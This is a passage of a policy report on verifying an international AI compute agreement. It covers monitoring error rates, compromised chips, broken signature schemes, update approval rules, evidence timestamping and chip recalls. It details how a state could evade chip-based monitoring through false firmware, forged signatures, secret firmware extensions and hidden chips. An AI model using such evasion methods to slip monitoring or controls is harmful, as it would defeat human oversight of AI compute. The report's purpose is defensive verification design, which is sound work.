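| Rule | Violations missed | Honest runs flagged |
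|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 1% |
| Two checks, either alarm counts | 4% | 1.99% |
| Two checks, both must raise an alarm | 36% | 0.01% |
| Three checks, at least two must raise an alarm | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| Six checks, any alarm counts | 0.006% | 5.9% |

Treating an alarm from either of two checks as a violation reduces missed violations from 20 to 4 per cent but nearly doubles false alarms. Requiring both checks to raise an alarm almost eliminates false alarms but misses more violations than a single check would.

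Violations are probably rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose inspectors examine 10,000 runs, of which 100 break the rules. If an alarm from either of two checks is enough to flag a run, they flag 96 of the violations and 197 honest runs, so about two thirds of the flagged runs are honest. Imposing sanctions after every alarm would soon destroy the agreement.

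Inspectors can improve the result by following up each alarm with a more thorough check, as the IAEA does. If the follow-up catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of honest runs, they get 91 confirmed violations and two false accusations. They also run the thorough check only 293 times instead of 10,000.

### Two signatures on one compromised chip

The 4 per cent figure is correct only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that both rely on the same chip, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the state secretly controls it. If the state does control the chip, both checks miss the violation. The overall chance of a miss is then 10% + 90% × 4%, or 13.6 per cent, more than three times the original figure.

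| Checks | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| One check that relies on the chip | 28% |
| Two checks that rely on the chip | 13.6% |
| Three checks that rely on the chip | 10.7% |
| Two checks that rely on the chip and one that doesn't | 2.7% |

A third check on the same chip barely helps, because it can't reduce the risk below 10 per cent. A third check elsewhere, with the same 20 per cent error rate, reduces the risk to 2.7 per cent.

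Two signatures from one chip can fail together, even when they use algorithms with unrelated mathematics, such as P-384 and ML-DSA. False firmware can give both algorithms the same false digest to sign. Both signatures would then be genuine, and inspectors would have no cryptographic reason to doubt them. An attacker who can read the chip's protected memory may also be able to steal both keys. Researchers extracted attestation keys from confidential-computing hardware in 2025.

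Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such hardware as mixed at best. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's systems for confidential computing and secure startup. The experts they interviewed recommended keeping security functions in a dedicated part of the chip, which leading AI chips lack.

Designers could put the ML-DSA key in a separate device from a different manufacturer. Someone who stole the AI chip's key would still need to break into the other device. But this wouldn't protect against false firmware if the device signed whatever digest the chip sent it. To provide independent evidence, the device would have to observe the work itself, as a network tap does.

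Separate devices can also share a design. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same devices, with simple, open designs that every side has examined. This makes it easier for rivals to trust the equipment, but a mistake that every examiner missed would be in every device. The IAEA's dual systems avoid this by using different kinds of device. An AI agreement could do the same by pairing a network tap with a power sensor, but its members would then have to examine two designs.

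### Cost, complexity and too few experts

The most precise outside monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, a second signature scheme is almost free if designers include it before manufacture.

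Each additional check also adds code that can fail. OpenZeppelin's auditors found 28 problems in Taiko's code in under four weeks. Six were critical, and two of those were in the rules for handling conflicting records. An AI agreement would need similar rules, and states would have a strong incentive to look for errors in them.

The shortage of experts may be the most serious objection. Early in 2025, Baker and colleagues found that little or no work was under way on most of the technical problems they listed. Many of the security experts they interviewed said the scenario differed from those they usually study, because a government might direct the chip designer, the manufacturer and the data centre to cheat together. Funding was also small. One programme granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on monitoring devices for AI chips, and another expected to spend between $2 million and $10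 million from 2025.

If there are too few people to examine one protocol properly, six hastily examined ones could give false confidence. AI may ease the shortage, since Baker and colleagues expected it to make formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, cheaper and more widely applicable. But if both sides used the same AI model to examine every device, a flaw the model missed could remain in all of them.

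The shortage affects some kinds of redundancy more than others. Cryptographers already study ML-DSA and SHA3-256 for other reasons, so an agreement that adds them needs experts mainly to check the implementation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need lawyers and investigators more than chip designers. Network taps and analogue sensors draw most directly on scarce security engineers, and it would be better to develop and attack one of these designs thoroughly before building both.

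## Could rival states replace a broken algorithm together?

Extra checks can keep an agreement working after a break, but someone still has to replace the broken algorithm in every monitored chip. Google can remove P-256 from Chrome on its own, but rival states would have to agree on a replacement, and each would have reason to distrust the other's choice. The state that proposes a new algorithm may know a weakness in it, and the update that installs it could also switch off the logging. Delay is dangerous too, because a state that can forge signatures benefits for as long as the old algorithm stays in use.

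### What a treaty partner could learn about a break

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three American companies told US officials about their progress in codebreaking, and that the private talks began in the summer. The public warning came on 2 December. In the months between, a treaty partner that relied on public statements would have accepted signatures that the United States had reason to doubt.

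After the warning, a partner could have used official guidance to narrow down the weakness, as Garrett tried to do. Experts used to consider P-256 about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. The NSA still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some older equipment, and Chrome will keep accepting certificate authorities' 2,048-bit RSA keys after it rejects their P-256 keys. This suggests that P-256 is now weaker than 2,048-bit RSA. Chrome still accepts P-256 but not 1,024-bit RSA in websites' own certificates, so Garrett tentatively treats 1,024-bit RSA as a lower limit on P-256's strength.

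NIST usually estimates that breaking those two sizes of RSA key takes about 2¹¹² and 2⁸⁰ steps. Even if both of Garrett's guesses are right, a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second might need either two weeks or 160 million years to break a P-256 key. The partner also couldn't tell which old records to doubt, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

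The secrecy is reasonable because, according to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty as warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. In an AI agreement, the adversary would also be the partner who needs the warning. China was already wary. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September the head of China's Ministry of State Security named two American models as cybersecurity risks, without alleging that anyone had used them against China.

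The imbalance may become permanent. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant AI-assisted codebreaking result. Reuters couldn't determine whether the rule would be binding. If it were, other states would have to assume that the United States had a head start on every break its companies found.

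While one state keeps a break secret, a hybrid still helps its rival, but the ability to replace algorithms quickly doesn't, because the rival doesn't know that it needs to replace anything. A hybrid also gives the state less reason to keep the break secret, since breaking one half is of little use by itself. The state might still keep quiet while it works on the other half.

### Proving a break without revealing the method

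A state might also falsely announce a break. If its logs contained an incriminating entry, it could disown the entry by claiming that the signature scheme was broken. It could also use a false alarm to rush through a replacement that it knew how to break.

An agreement could require a state that claims to have broken a signature algorithm to demonstrate the attack. The other state generates a new key pair, keeps the private key secret, and sends the claimant the public key and a message of its choice. If the claimant returns a valid signature on that message, the attack is real, and the method stays secret. The claimant's response time is also an upper limit on how long the attack takes on its machines.

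The test doesn't work for a weakness that nobody can yet exploit in practice. The claimant could break smaller keys instead, but the two sides might disagree about what that implies for full-size ones. The rival's researchers would also learn from a successful demonstration that there is an attack to find.

States could reveal less by exchanging lists of the algorithms that survived their attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group similarly asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A dishonest state could list an algorithm it had secretly broken, so its partner would still have to run its own tests.

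### Who signs the update

The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose accepts new firmware once *k* of *n* chosen parties have signed it. Their sample code checks every signature the same way, so one break would let an attacker forge them all.

Giving each party a different signature scheme would reduce this risk, but how much depends on the number of signatures the chips require. Suppose states A, B and C each use their own scheme, and A secretly breaks B's. If the chips require two signatures, A can sign for itself, forge B's signature and take over every chip. If they require all three, C can still stop A by refusing to sign.

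In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the policy companion to the technical report, Aarne and Petrie prefer to require signatures from every member of a small group of major states. Any member can then veto an abusive rule, but it can also veto a repair. In the example, B needs an update to replace its broken scheme, and A could refuse to sign it and defend the refusal as caution about an untested algorithm.

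Under their plan, firmware would expire after a period such as three months, and a chip without a newer version would lock. A majority could extend the current version if negotiations stalled. Aarne and Petrie see two ways to abuse this arrangement. A state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could block updates to disable everyone else's. Or a few states could agree to stricter firmware and then secretly sign an extension of the old version for some of their own data centres.

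Proposed remedies for secret extensions include requiring more signatures on each extension, having chips report which version they run, and having each state keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs. All of these depend on secure signatures. A state that could forge signatures could supply the missing approvals, fake the chips' reports and sign extensions without using the numbering device. The remedies would therefore be weakest when the states were trying to replace a broken signature scheme.

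Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates. But neither their account of the update process nor Aarne and Petrie's analysis of rule changes includes a procedure for replacing a failed signature scheme.

### A replacement chosen in advance

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals guard against hidden weaknesses by justifying every design choice to one another. They could hardly do this properly in an emergency, so negotiators could choose a reserve algorithm before the chips are made, install it alongside the others, and test it on sample chips every year.

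An agreement could let any one state activate the reserve scheme without the others' consent, which would avoid the veto problem. If chips already require signatures under two schemes, requiring a third can't make forgery easier, so this rule would be fairly safe even if someone forged the signature on an activation order. Each state would need its reserve signing keys ready, or activation would block genuine updates too.

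| Change | Who should approve it | What a forged order could do |
|---|---|---|
| Also require the reserve scheme | Any one state | Make chips demand an unnecessary signature |
| Stop requiring an old scheme | Every state | Leave fewer schemes for an attacker to break |
| Install new code | Every state | Give the forger control of the chip |
| Extend the current version | A majority | Keep known flaws in use for longer |

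Each state could also contribute one of the schemes in a signature hybrid. The hybrid is secure as long as one of its schemes is, so a state that trusted only its own scheme could still accept its rival's as the other.

Aarne and Petrie describe a similar arrangement for hardware. Two rival blocs each design and build a security processor to the same specification, and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. This protects against a backdoor in either processor but not against a late break, because processors built to the same specification would normally use the same signature scheme. To cover both risks, the device could compare the processors' log entries, and each processor could then sign with its own bloc's scheme.

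### Inspections during the change

After a signature scheme is broken, a chip can't use it to authenticate a new key, because a forger could use the same scheme to register an ordinary computer as a monitored chip. A chip with a hybrid signature can still authenticate the new key with its second scheme. If the chips had no hybrid, inspectors would have to visit each chip, check its identity and record its new public key. They would also have to write the new firmware directly to its storage, since false firmware could report that it had installed an update when it hadn't.

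Shavit's staffing estimate implies about 1,000 chip inspections per inspector per year. At that rate, 24 inspectors could re-register the 2,000 chips in the running example in a month, but his full staff would need 43 years to re-register ten million chips. Re-registering whole racks at once would be faster, but inspectors would probably still have to start with the largest data centres and treat the rest as unmonitored.

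*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes physical inspections among the protections that would make flaws in early verification systems hard to exploit. It doesn't propose using inspections in place of those systems while chips change algorithms. An agreement would need to grant inspectors access for that purpose from the start, because a state exploiting the break would have a strong reason to refuse it later.

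### Keeping old records valid

New algorithms protect new logs, but inspectors may still need to rely on logs from 2028. The IETF has a standard method for preserving such evidence, *Evidence Record Syntax* (RFC 4998), which Tobias Gondrom, Ralf Brandner and Ulrich Pordesch published in 2007. It relies on timestamp authorities, which sign a digest together with the current date. For the 7,000 log entries in the running example, it would work as follows:

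1. In 2028, an archive arranges the hashes of the entries in a tree, and an authority stamps the top. One stamp covers every entry, and at most 13 hashes connect any entry to it.
2. If the authority's signature scheme begins to look weak, the archive hashes the old stamp and has an authority stamp the result under a stronger scheme. The archive doesn't need the entries for this step.
3. If the hash function begins to look weak, the archive hashes every entry again with a new function, adds a hash of all the earlier stamps, and gets a stamp for the new tree.
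4. An inspector who checks an entry in 2040 follows the stamps in order. Each one has to have been secure when the next was made.

If someone breaks P-384 in 2030, a new stamp from 2029 under a different scheme still proves that the entry existed before the break.

Replacing the hash function is harder for training records, because the state keeps the transcripts and the inspectors hold only digests. The state could hash a different file with the new function. Inspectors would find the mismatch when they eventually compared the transcript with both digests, but the state could then blame a clerical error. It would be safer to compute both digests from the same file inside the sealed cluster at the time of renewal.

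Renewal can come too late if the break is secret. Suppose a state breaks the timestamp signatures in 2030. It forges a log entry and a matching stamp, dates both to 2028 and puts them in its own archive. In 2031 an honest authority renews the stamp, and in 2032 the break becomes public. The renewed stamp is genuine, but it proves only that the entry existed in 2031. If nobody disclosed when the break happened, inspectors wouldn't know which renewals to trust.

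The states could avoid this by stamping every record under two unrelated schemes from the beginning. They could also renew the stamps every year under a new, unrelated scheme instead of waiting for a warning. A forger who had broken only the 2028 scheme couldn't produce the stamp that a genuine entry would have received in 2029. Authorities from both sides should issue the stamps, because a dishonest authority can sign a false date without breaking any scheme.

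The update rules in the two reports by Petrie and Aarne cover future firmware, not old evidence. RFC 4998 was designed for ordinary archives, so negotiators would have to adapt it to confidential training records and rival timestamp authorities.

### Chips that can't change

Other industries already face the problem of permanent keys. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) calls for an urgent move to post-quantum protection of firmware. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), on security chips for cars, recommends ways to revoke and replace keys during a vehicle's life of more than 10 to 15 years. But a new key doesn't help if the chip's permanent startup code supports only the broken algorithm. The states in an AI agreement would then have to recall the chips, wait for replacements, or place less trust in the existing chips.

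A state could use a recall to hide chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that an owner could report chips as lost in transit when they were in a secret data centre. Inspectors would therefore need to count and seal the chips before shipment, then watch their destruction.

Rushing production of the replacements adds a risk that compromised devices will go undetected. Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. If a cheat had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If the factory saved time by testing only one in 5,000, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Replacement is also slow. Petrie and Aarne allow 3.7 to 7.9 years for it, including one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading chip designs.

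The states could instead keep the old chips but stop relying on their signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that monitors the data going in and out. This card could sign its own records with a signature scheme that hasn't been broken. The card would be quicker to introduce than a new AI chip but easier to disconnect, so the server would need a sealed enclosure. Until the cards arrived, inspectors could remove network cables to limit how many old chips could work together.
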